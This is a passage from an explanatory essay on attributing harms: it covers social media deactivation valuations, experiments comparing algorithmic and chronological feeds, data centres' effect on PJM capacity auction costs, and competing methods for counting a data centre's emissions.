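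Suppose she really needs $50. If she asks for $80 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she asks for $20 and it draws $30, she gets less than the account is worth to her. Asking for $50 avoids both mistakes.

Each user gave three valuations:

1. The payment she would need to deactivate her account while other students kept theirs.
2. The payment she would need once the team had asked every other participating student at her university to deactivate for money.
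3. The amount she would pay, or would need to receive, for all participating students to deactivate together, herself included.

For the last of these, the team promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so that nobody had to worry about the cost to her friends. Non-users gave only this valuation. The averages were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
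| User leaves after the others have had the same offer | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves, users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, users' and non-users' answers | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and credits them to Bursztyn and colleagues' December 2025 article in the *American Economic Review*. Older figures still circulate from an October 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, which put the prices at $59 and $28 for TikTok and at $47 and $10 for Instagram. Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* repeats the TikTok pair. The figures probably changed because of the sample, since the working paper covered only 291 TikTok users and excluded anyone who had taken the survey more than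 once. Both versions reach the same conclusion.

The $43 for TikTok is higher than the $24 because it also includes non-users, who would pay an average of $65 to have everyone else leave. The combined figure therefore depends on the share of non-users in the sample. They made up nearly half of the final TikTok sample but only about a third of the students who started the survey, partly because many users declined to join a deactivation study. If non-users counted for a third, the combined figure would be about $38.

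### How the verdict reverses

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to its users by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Let $u$ stand for how well off a student is, depending on whether she and the others use the platform. The usual measure, consumer surplus, is

$$u(\text{on},\ \text{others on}) - u(\text{off},\ \text{others on})$$

For the average TikTok user this is $55. The value of the platform compared with a world without it is

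$$u(\text{on},\ \text{others on}) - u(\text{off},\ \text{others off})$$

and this is −$24. The student, the app and the four weeks are the same in both lines. Only the last term differs, and it turns a benefit of $55 into a loss of $24.

These figures also show how bad it is to be left out. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses it. Leaving alone would cost her another $55 and take her to −$79. She pays for her account, in effect, to avoid something worse. For Instagram, the same sum puts a student who leaves alone at −$53. The second valuation fills in the remaining case, in which she stays on TikTok after the others have gone:

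| | Other students on TikTok | Other students off TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| She is on | −$24 | +$39 |
| She is off | −$79 | $0 |

The table is approximate, because it combines averages and because the team only asked the other students to leave, so some might have stayed. But it shows why agreeing to quit together may not be enough. In both columns, the average student is better off with an account. Even after her friends had left, she would want $39 to stay away, so she and her friends would be tempted to go back.

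Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off. They suggest that students might enjoy being among the few on campus who still see the latest trends. If so, a group that agreed to quit would need some way to hold its members to the agreement.

The size of the group also matters when setting a tax. In a game-theory paper that Donaldson describes, Akerlof, Holden and Thornton divide users into instigators, who join early for the status, and resistors, who join later because they would be worse off staying away. A tax equal to the harm that one more user does might not break up such a network, because one user's departure hardly changes its size. Breaking it up could take a ban or a tax high enough to drive nearly everyone off.

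Bursztyn and colleagues similarly reason that a tax high enough to make every user in their sample quit would leave the sample better off. A small tax has mixed effects because it shrinks the network for those who remain but eases the pressure on those who stay away.

### A deactivation that never happened

The campus-wide deactivation never took place, so the students' answers are predictions about a month-long deactivation that none of them experienced. The team had promised to run it at any university where it recruited two-thirds of the students, but it never recruited that many anywhere. On average, students in the Instagram and map-app surveys thought there was about a 45% chance that it would. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come close to deception. They also found that students who thought the deactivation more likely were no more favourable to the platforms,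 which suggests that disbelief didn't produce the negative values.

The map apps provide a check on whether students merely disliked technology companies. Nobody is likely to feel left out because friends use Google Maps, so if such dislike were the whole explanation, students should have wanted to switch off the maps as well. They placed a positive value on map apps by both measures, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them. But the value did fall when the question changed from leaving alone to everyone leaving, so some of the fall for Instagram may come from a general dislike of big companies or of other people's phone use. The fall for Instagram was significantly larger than the fall for maps, and this difference is better evidence of harm to people who stay away than the Instagram fall alone.

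The averages also hide disagreement. Only 46% of Instagram users wanted everyone to deactivate, against 60% of TikTok users, so Instagram's users would have voted to keep it. The median Instagram user would have needed $10 to accept everyone deactivating, but on average users would have paid $6 to be rid of the platform for a month, because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly. The verdict on Instagram therefore depends on whether an analyst counts votes or adds up what users would pay.

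The people who took part may differ from those who didn't. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without the platform. Among those who refused, 39% did. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so the preference is common among student users overall but may fall just short of a majority. All of them were students, most were women, and the average age in the whole sample was 21. Older people may care less about missing out and more about news or entertainment.

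A month without TikTok on campus is also a long way from a world without TikTok:

| Share of users who would prefer it gone | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| From their campus for four weeks, with money at stake | 60% | 46% |
| From the world, with no money at stake | 33% | 57% |

TikTok is the less welcome platform by the first measure, and Instagram is by the second. The questions differ in length, reach and incentive, so the answers don't show which difference matters most. A student might like a month off an app she would hate to lose permanently. Many friends would also have stayed online, because campus is only part of a student's network. The students estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

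Most also used more than one platform. If only TikTok had been removed, they could have spent the month on Instagram instead, and closing both might be much better or much worse than the two separate results suggest. It is also unclear whether dividing one large platform into several small ones would help, because a student can feel left out of a small network too.

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group mentioned the fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. These motives suggest different remedies. People with an addiction might benefit from quitting on their own, whereas people who fear missing out need their friends to quit too. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together,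 so they have a commercial interest in the second remedy.

A company could also keep the platform running and change the features that leave people worse off for staying away. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X hides full threads. According to Donaldson, Instagram experimented with hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021. Users felt less lonely and less negative, but Instagram made the change optional. Among platform features, researchers have most closely studied the algorithm that decides which posts a user sees.

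### The comparison feed in the 2020 election

Large platforms rank posts mainly by predicting what each user will engage with. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. Researchers usually measure the effects of such ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

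Guess and colleagues ran the best-known comparison on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. They gave some users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change altered the political content users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Guess and colleagues measured these effects over periods of up to three months.

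In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm, which altered the feed of the users who kept it. This could change the measured effect of ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 100 posts, the usual algorithm shows 10 misleading ones, the emergency version shows 6 and a chronological feed shows 5. An experiment during the emergency would find that ranking adds 1 misleading post per 100, while the same experiment in an ordinary month would find that it adds 5. Both results would be correct, but a reader who took the first as the effect of Facebook's usual algorithm would greatly underestimate that effect.

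The objection limits the null result to the milder feed, but the usual feed might not have changed attitudes either. Studies done without a platform's help face the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues, who worked independently of X, warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Recording what each group actually sees throughout the study would at least let researchers describe both feeds.

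### Two comparisons for Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with two alternatives. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

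The algorithm chose angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they said they liked the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. An analyst who treats time spent as the benefit will therefore credit the algorithm with a much larger benefit than one who asks people what they want to see.

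The researchers then built a second comparison feed for each user from the ten tweets she most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty she had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but it was also more one-sided. Partisanship fell mostly because the feed dropped tweets by the other side, and hostility fell mostly because it dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

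Many tweets had tied scores, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweets instead, the feed contained much less hostility without becoming more one-sided. So even "what users say they want" can describe several feeds, depending on how ties are broken.

The exercise could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already chosen. With a larger pool, people might have picked more civil tweets from the other side. The audit also measured people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

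### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to test both switching the ranking algorithm on and switching it off. Of the people they recruited, 76% already used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people changed feeds and the rest kept the one they had. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

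Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched placed higher priority on issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

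| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the platform | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative shift on the overall index | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The figures in the table are standard deviations. The fall in use after switching off wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

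Switching the ranked feed on had a significant effect and switching it off did not, and this difference is unlikely to be an accident of sample size. A null result can occur because a group is too small, but this one comes from the larger group. About 3,800 people began on the ranked feed and about 1,200 on the chronological one. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for switching off, which excludes a fall of that size. It also excludes a fall of 0.04, the smallest effect in the interval for switching on.

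Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason in the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, and still see those accounts' posts in their chronological feed. This could also help to explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. It is compatible with Bagchi and colleagues' objection that the comparison feed may have been milder than usual.

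The two groups on X hadn't been formed at random, however. People who had chosen the chronological feed were more often college graduates and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who chose that feed may also have wanted more control over what they read, which the survey didn't measure. The conservative shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. X is only one platform, and its owner can change what the algorithm promotes, so the shift may not go in the same direction elsewhere.

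A regulator who orders X to switch off its algorithm shouldn't expect current users' opinions to return within seven weeks to what they would have been without it, even if the algorithm did influence them. To predict the effect of her order on these users, the better evidence comes from people who have just switched the algorithm off. Results from people who have just switched it on are better for estimating how it has already influenced current users and how it might influence people who haven't joined yet.

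Turning ranking on or off is also a crude change. Another team, whose work Gauthier and colleagues cite, used a browser extension to move posts up or down in X's ranked feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed users' feelings about the other party. A test of the whole algorithm can therefore find no effect on polarisation even when some of the posts it ranks do affect it.

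### Why no feed is neutral

A chronological feed also ranks posts, by time, which favours accounts that post often. If a user follows a newspaper that posts forty times a day and a friend who posts once, forty of the forty-one posts in her feed come from the newspaper. On X, news organisations wrote about 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, against 11% in the ranked feeds. Depending on which feed is the baseline, this difference can be described as the algorithm suppressing news or the chronological feed oversupplying it.

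The chronological feed also depends on the algorithm it is supposed to exclude. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time its choices affect the chronological feed too. After people in the experiment on X had switched the algorithm on, conservative accounts wrote about 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for similar people who had never switched. An analyst who used the chronological feed from after the switch as the baseline would miss those 9 points, because they would be present in both the baseline and the algorithmic feed.

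Researchers could reduce this problem by studying new users, or by rebuilding a feed from the accounts a person followed before first seeing the ranked one, but neither gives a neutral baseline. New users still have to find accounts, and most platforms suggest some. A feed in random order would remove the advantage of posting late in the day but keep the advantage of posting often. A feed that gave each followed account equal space would remove both advantages, but it would treat a close friend the same as a shop the user barely remembers.

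The chronological feed is still a sensible baseline for a user deciding which tab to open on X, because it is the alternative she has. A court judging whether the company took enough care would instead need as its baseline a feed the company should have built, perhaps one that people say they prefer, with less hostile posts first.

### When everybody's feed changes

All of these feed experiments changed what some people saw while nearly everyone else kept their existing feed. People also tailor their posts to the feed. If angry posts reach more readers, users may learn to write angrier ones, which then appear in chronological feeds as well. Milli and colleagues point out that neither their own audit nor the research by Guess and colleagues captures this effect.

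A hypothetical platform shows how much an experiment could miss. While its algorithm is on, 30% of the posts people write are angry, and the algorithm ranks these higher, so they make up 45% of the average ranked feed. A chronological feed shows posts in the order they were posted, so 30% of them are angry. If the company switched off ranking for everyone, angry posts would lose their advantage, and after a few months only 20% of new posts would be angry.

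| | Angry posts written | In a ranked feed | In a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking on for nearly everyone | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Ranking off for everyone | 20% | – | 20% |

A researcher who moves a few hundred people to the chronological feed compares 45% with 30% and finds an effect of 15 percentage points. The algorithm's effect on the whole platform is 25 points, because the algorithm also changed what people wrote. That change accounts for the other 10 points, but it affects every user, including those in the chronological group, so she can't detect it by comparing her groups.

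Effects on other people could also go in the opposite direction. If everyone had a chronological feed, users might compete by posting more often, and angry people might have more to say. If the share of angry posts written then rose to 35%, switching off ranking would reduce angry posts in the average feed by only 10 percentage points, and the small experiment would have exaggerated the benefit. Studying readers one at a time cannot show which case applies.

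Larger experiments can also change their own control group, as the app ban did when scams moved to the next town. Suppose a company moves half its users to a chronological feed and they share fewer hostile posts. Their followers in the other half then see fewer hostile posts too, so comparing the halves understates the effect.

Researchers could capture more of the effect by changing feeds for whole groups of people who mostly read one another, such as the students at one university. On the invented platform, suppose 60% of the posts a student sees come from fellow students. If the whole campus switched and its students wrote only for each other, 20% of the campus posts and 30% of the other posts would be angry, so 24% of all the posts she sees would be. The measured effect would be 21 points, much closer to the full 25. It would be smaller if students kept writing for followers elsewhere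 who still had ranked feeds. The researchers would need many campuses, because two universities can differ for reasons unrelated to their feeds.

Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, which comes closer than any paid deactivation to removing the platforms from a whole social circle. Donaldson quotes Holden's view that the ban's effectiveness remains to be seen. It will also be hard to measure, because the law covers every Australian under 16 at once and leaves no children of the same age and country to compare them with.

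## Charging data centres for electricity prices and emissions

Researchers can estimate how data centres affect electricity prices by recalculating past auction prices without the data centres' demand, because the power plants' offers are on file. This is closer to a true rerun than they can get with Instagram, since they can't repeat the same year in a whole country with and without it. The watchdog of the largest US grid did this recalculation for the last four auctions of future supply and attributed $29.4 billion of costs to data centres.

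### An auction with and without data centres

The grid operator PJM serves about 67 million people in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. Besides electricity, it buys capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available in a future year. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, using a forecast of demand, as Utility Dive explains. Plant owners state the lowest payment they would accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first until it has enough. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, even if the owner offered to take less.

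A little extra demand can therefore raise everyone's bill a lot. Suppose three plants each offer 50 megawatts (MW), at $50, $100 and $300 per MW per day. A town that needs 100 MW can use the two cheaper plants, so the price is $100 and the bill is $10,000 a day. If a new data centre adds 20 MW of demand, PJM needs the third plant too, so the price rises to $300 and the total bill to $36,000. The data centre pays $6,000 of that, and the town pays $30,000 for the same 100 MW that used to cost it $10,000.

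Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, makes this comparison with the real offers. It removes the data centres' demand from the forecast, holds everything else constant and recalculates the bill. The table combines figures from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) and *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The author calculated the 2025/26 charge by subtraction, as well as some of the percentages. Each year runs from June to May.

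| Year | Data centre demand in the forecast | Total bill | Due to data centres | Share of the bill | Increase over the bill without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $14.7bn | $9.3bn | 64% | 174% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $16.1bn | $7.3bn | 45% | 82.1% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $16.4bn | $6.5bn | 40% | 65.5% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $16.4bn | $6.3bn | 38% | 62% |
| All four | – | $63.6bn | $29.4bn | 46% | 86% |

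The last two columns show the same amount of money as a percentage of two different bills, and either percentage can be correctly reported. For 2027/28, $6.5 billion is 40% of the actual bill of $16.4 billion and 65.5% of the $9.9 billion that customers would have paid without the data centres.

The totals differ somewhat from what customers pay because, as PJM points out, suppliers who own power plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price for the demand those plants or contracts cover.

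The monitor's reruns also hold the power plants' behaviour fixed, so they measure the effect of data centre demand on one auction with the existing plants. Without data centres, lower prices would have led some owners to retire old plants, which would have pushed prices back up. But data centres may also discourage new supply. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, investors find new plants unappealing partly because nobody knows how much data centre demand there will be.

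### Why the charge fell as demand grew

Data centre demand nearly tripled between the first and last auctions in the table, but the charge fell by a third. Per megawatt, it dropped from about $1.2 million to $0.3 million. This happened because the price has had a ceiling since the 2026/27 auction, not because data centres became easier to serve. Once the price reaches that ceiling, further demand can't raise it.

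The price ceiling came from an agreement between PJM and the governor of Pennsylvania. PJM buys capacity according to a demand curve, which sets a high price when capacity is scarce and a lower one as it becomes plentiful. The curve's reference point is the reliability requirement, the capacity PJM needs to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) describes PJM's proposal to add the ceiling by drawing a horizontal line at the maximum price until it met the existing curve, so that the flat stretch would run past the reliability requirement. Monitoring Analytics wanted the flat stretch to end at 99% of the requirement.

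The 2028/29 auction cleared at its ceiling of $325 per MW per day. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), PJM obtained 149,182 MW of capacity in all, 6,831 MW less than it required. With this shortage, PJM would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and a higher risk of outages, though outages are not certain.

These figures make it possible to test whether removing one data centre would have changed the price. PJM finds its requirement by multiplying forecast peak demand by 0.9401, which is below 1 because it counts each plant at a discount for the times when it may not be available. The shortage after removing $L$ megawatts of demand is therefore

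$$6{,}831 - 0.9401 \times L$$

and the price stays at $325 as long as there is still a shortage. The next table is the author's calculation, not PJM's or the monitor's.

| Demand removed | Capacity compared with the requirement | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,831 MW short | $325 |
| One very large data centre (1,000 MW) | 5,891 MW short | $325 |
| Five of them (5,000 MW) | 2,131 MW short | $325 |
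| 7,267 MW | Exactly enough | $325, or just starting to fall |
| All data centres (21,470 MW) | 13,353 MW to spare | Well below $325 |

If the flat stretch ended where the monitor recommended, the price would start to fall once about 5,660 MW was removed. Either way, no single data centre affected the price. The calculation assumes that plant owners make the same offers and that the data centre's location on the grid doesn't matter.

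Other customers might even pay more without the data centre. PJM would buy the same capacity at the same price, so the bill would still be $16.4 billion, and the remaining customers would cover the roughly $100 million that the data centre would have paid. However, the capacity shortage would be 940 MW smaller. When the price is at the ceiling, an extra data centre harms other customers by making the grid less reliable, and the bill doesn't reflect that harm.

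The operators of twenty-one such data centres could each truthfully say that they had not raised anyone's capacity price, yet together they would account for nearly all of the $6.3 billion. This is an extreme case of the problem of the three apps, because the separate charges add up to zero.

Because of the ceiling, the bill also understates the joint harm. PJM estimates that without the ceiling and floor, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the bill would have been $13.3 billion higher. The next auction also has a ceiling of $337.83, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). So if data centre demand keeps growing, an official who tracks only the monitor's dollar figure may see little change while the shortage gets worse.

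### Existing data centres and forecast ones

Much of the data centre demand in these auctions doesn't exist yet. The forecast for 2027/28 included 13,018 MW of growth beyond the roughly 4,053 MW already running. Utility Dive reported in January 2026 that data centres not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centres added to that year's costs. Over the first three auctions, the forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion for all data centres over the same period.

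The difference, $1.8 billion, is what existing data centres add to other customers' costs when the forecast ones have already been removed. Removing the existing ones first gives a different figure, so the subtraction alone doesn't establish what existing data centres cost other customers.

For 2027/28, PJM was 6,517 MW short of its requirement, which it set by multiplying peak demand by 0.926. By the author's calculation, removing only the existing data centres would have reduced the requirement by about 3,750 MW. The auction would still have been short and the price still at its ceiling, so the existing data centres would be charged nothing and the forecast ones the whole $6.5 billion. If the forecast data centres were removed first, they would be charged $6.2 billion and the existing ones $0.3 billion.

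The order of removal makes little difference there, but it can make a very large one. Suppose two companies each plan half of the forecast growth, or 6,509 MW. Removing one company's growth reduces the requirement by about 6,030 MW, which still leaves a shortage of nearly 500 MW and keeps the price at the ceiling. The price falls only when the other company's growth is removed too, so the company removed second is charged about $6.2 billion and the first is charged nothing, although their plans are identical. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which would charge each company about $3.1 billion.

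If a data centre is in the forecast, customers pay for capacity to serve it even if it is never built. In that case, the harm comes from the forecast, which depends on what developers told their utilities and how strictly the utilities and PJM checked it. PJM has since tightened its checks on large projects. An analyst who removes the data centre but leaves the forecast unchanged would find no effect on the price.

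### Other explanations for the same bill

Before it blamed data centres for the 2025/26 bill, the monitor had blamed PJM's rules. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) reran the auction with three changes:

1. Wind, solar and storage projects, which were exempt from the duty to offer their capacity, all had to offer it.
2. PJM counted certain plants in the Baltimore area as supply. It was relying on them to keep the grid reliable but had left them out of the auction.
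3. PJM rated gas plants by what they can produce in winter, when most of the risk of shortages arises, and not by their lower summer output.

The results can stand beside the later figure for data centres:

| Change to the 2025/26 auction | Reduction in the $14.7bn bill |
|---|---|
| Exempt projects and retained plants included | $5.1bn |
| Retained plants included, winter ratings used | $6.4bn |
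| All three changes | $7.6bn |
| Data centres removed | $9.3bn |

The $5.1 billion and the $9.3 billion add up to $14.5 billion, just under the whole bill. If the two figures could validly be added, customers would have got the year's capacity for almost nothing. Including all three rule changes raises the total to $17 billion, which is $2.3 billion more than the bill.

The charges overlap because a high price needs both strong demand and limited supply. The auction cleared on the steep part of the demand curve, where a small change in capacity moves the price a lot. Including the exempt and retained plants raised cleared capacity by only 1.7% but cut the bill by 35%. On that part of the curve, a single large data centre could well have moved the price. But whichever change comes first brings the price down to a flatter part of the curve, so the next change lowers it by less.

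The monitor warns that its separate results are "not strictly additive", so it also ran the rule changes in combination. The combined runs show that the savings overlap. Winter ratings save another $2.5 billion once the other two changes are in place, and including the exempt projects last saves only $1.2 billion. None of these runs removes the data centres as well, so they can't show how much of the $9.3 billion would remain under better rules.

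The monitor's statements about causes have been less careful than its calculations. In October 2024, its head, Joseph Bowring, presented its review to Pennsylvania legislators in *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring* (Bowring, 2024). According to that review, the extreme prices for 2025/26 "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals" of supply and demand. By June 2025, the monitor was attributing conditions in the market "almost entirely" to data centres, the American Public Power Association reported. The rules and the data centres may both have been necessary for such high prices, but they can't both have been the main cause.

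PJM attributes the shortage in 2027/28 to a surge in data centre demand combined with a supply chain that could not deliver new equipment fast enough. Someone who reran the auction with more gas turbines could therefore charge a turbine manufacturer as well, and that charge would overlap with the others.

### Who gains from the higher price

Most of the extra money goes to companies that own power plants. Suppose a plant would have stayed open for $100 per MW per day and now gets $325. The other $225 is a pecuniary externality, which cancels out in the total because it is a transfer from customers to the owner.

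In the 2028/29 auction, new plants and improvements to existing ones supplied 525 MW, or 0.4% of the capacity that cleared. In PJM's simulation without a price ceiling, the additional $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more from the same offers. In the short run, a higher price mostly pays existing plants more. Some of the extra money keeps old plants from closing, and a price that investors expect to last may bring new ones. The extra fuel, equipment and risk of blackouts are real costs, but the reruns don't measure them separately.

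The transfer still matters to the people who pay it, and Monitoring Analytics objects to it strongly. It wants to take data centres out of the shared auction. Data centres would instead bring their own new power plants or buy capacity from new plants in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts that put no cost or risk on other customers. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A separate auction would also make much of the counterfactual arithmetic unnecessary, because the data centres' capacity would have its own visible price.

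Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres' effect on capacity costs made up $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of the wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026. This figure excludes their effects on the price of electricity itself and on the cost of power lines. The wholesale price rose by 46% in a year, but a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole rise to data centres. In 2025, for example, fuel and similar costs accounted for the largest part of the increase in energy prices.

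Growing demand can also lower retail prices, since a large share of a household's bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity flows through it. For example, if a local network costs $500 million a year and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, the network cost is $50 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that uses another million megawatt-hours would lower this to about $47 if the new equipment it needed cost $20 million a year, but raise it to about $53 if that equipment cost $80 million a year.

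Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that inflation-adjusted retail electricity prices tended to fall in the US states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024. This doesn't contradict the monitor, because the study covers the years before PJM's capacity price jumped from $28.92 in 2024/25 to $269.92 in 2025/26, and many of those states had spare capacity. The study also compares states with one another, so it can't show what prices in any one state would have been without its data centres.

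### How much of this is AI

The monitor's figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that store photos, stream films and run payroll software. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and that AI servers accounted for a little over 40 of them, less than a quarter. AI's share of the planned growth is probably much larger.

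A charge for AI alone depends heavily on AI's share of data centre demand. If AI were a quarter of the data centre demand forecast for 2028/29, removing it would reduce PJM's requirement by about 5,050 MW. The auction would still fall short of the requirement, so on the author's calculation AI would be charged nothing, provided the price stays at the ceiling whenever supply is below the reliability requirement. Removing AI would lower the price only if AI were more than about a third of the demand. If it were half, removing it would create a surplus, and AI might be charged a large part of the $6.3 billion.

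If an official instead divided the data centres' joint charge in proportion to their electricity use, the official would charge AI a quarter of it, or $1.6 billion, in the first case. A statement such as "AI added billions to power bills" therefore needs both an estimate of AI's share and a rule for dividing a joint charge, and the monitor's reruns provide neither.

### Four emissions figures for one data centre

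Emissions raise the same difficulties, with the complication that companies may choose between methods that give very different results. Suppose a grid supplies 110 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour, of which a data centre uses 10. Wind and nuclear plants produce 60 MWh without emissions. Gas plants produce the other 50 MWh and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, or 20 tonnes in total.

The grid's average emissions rate, its total emissions divided by its total output, is about 0.18 tonnes per MWh. At this rate, the data centre's share for using 10 MWh is 1.8 tonnes. But if the data centre shut down, the wind and nuclear plants would keep running and the gas plants would produce 10 MWh less. Emissions would fall by 4 tonnes, because the gas plants emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh. This is the marginal rate, the rate of the plants that respond to a change in demand.

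Real grids show a similar gap. Recent editions of the EPA's public calculator have used an average rate of about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for electricity used, and a marginal rate of more than 0.6 for electricity saved.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounts, has two methods for purchased electricity. The location-based method applies the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method follows contracts, so a company that buys certificates from a wind farm can report zero emissions for the electricity they cover, even if its data centre uses that electricity when the wind isn't blowing. For its 2024 financial year, Microsoft reported almost 10 million tonnes by the first method and about 0.26 million by the second.

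Both methods are attributional, since they only divide up existing emissions. In a consequential assessment, the answer depends on whether the wind farm would have been there anyway:

| Method | Tonnes charged to the data centre |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 1.8 |
| Market-based, with certificates from an existing wind farm | 0 |
| Consequential, with certificates from an existing wind farm | 4 |
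| Consequential, if its contract caused a new wind farm to supply 10 MWh | 0 |

The market-based method gives zero emissions in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a company changed the grid or only bought the right to claim cleaner electricity.

Data centres account for 21,470 MW of the 165,954 MW of peak demand for 2028/29 in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), or 13%. Their attributional share of the capacity auction bill would be about $2.1 billion, while the consequential figure, from the monitor's rerun, is $6.3 billion.

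Marginal rates are harder to establish than average ones, because nobody can observe which plant responded to a particular data centre. They also depend on the timescale. An extra megawatt-hour used tonight probably comes from an existing gas or coal plant, but over twenty years, steady demand leads companies to build new plants, which could be solar farms or gas turbines. In 2025, PJM's average demand rose by 3.7%. Coal generation rose by 19% and solar generation by 41%, while gas generation fell slightly. Higher fuel prices could explain part of that shift, so these figures can't be used to identify which plants supplied the data centres.

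In October 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol published draft changes to its rules for reporting emissions from electricity use. Under the draft, a company using the market-based method would need certificates for electricity generated in the same hour it used power, on a grid that could deliver it. Certificates for solar power generated at noon, for example, could no longer cover a data centre's electricity use at midnight. The organisation planned to finish the revision in 2027 and was considering consequential measures separately. Hourly matching would make the attributional figure more believable, but certificates from a wind farm built ten years ago would still qualify if they met the hour and grid requirements.

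### One tonne in three accounts

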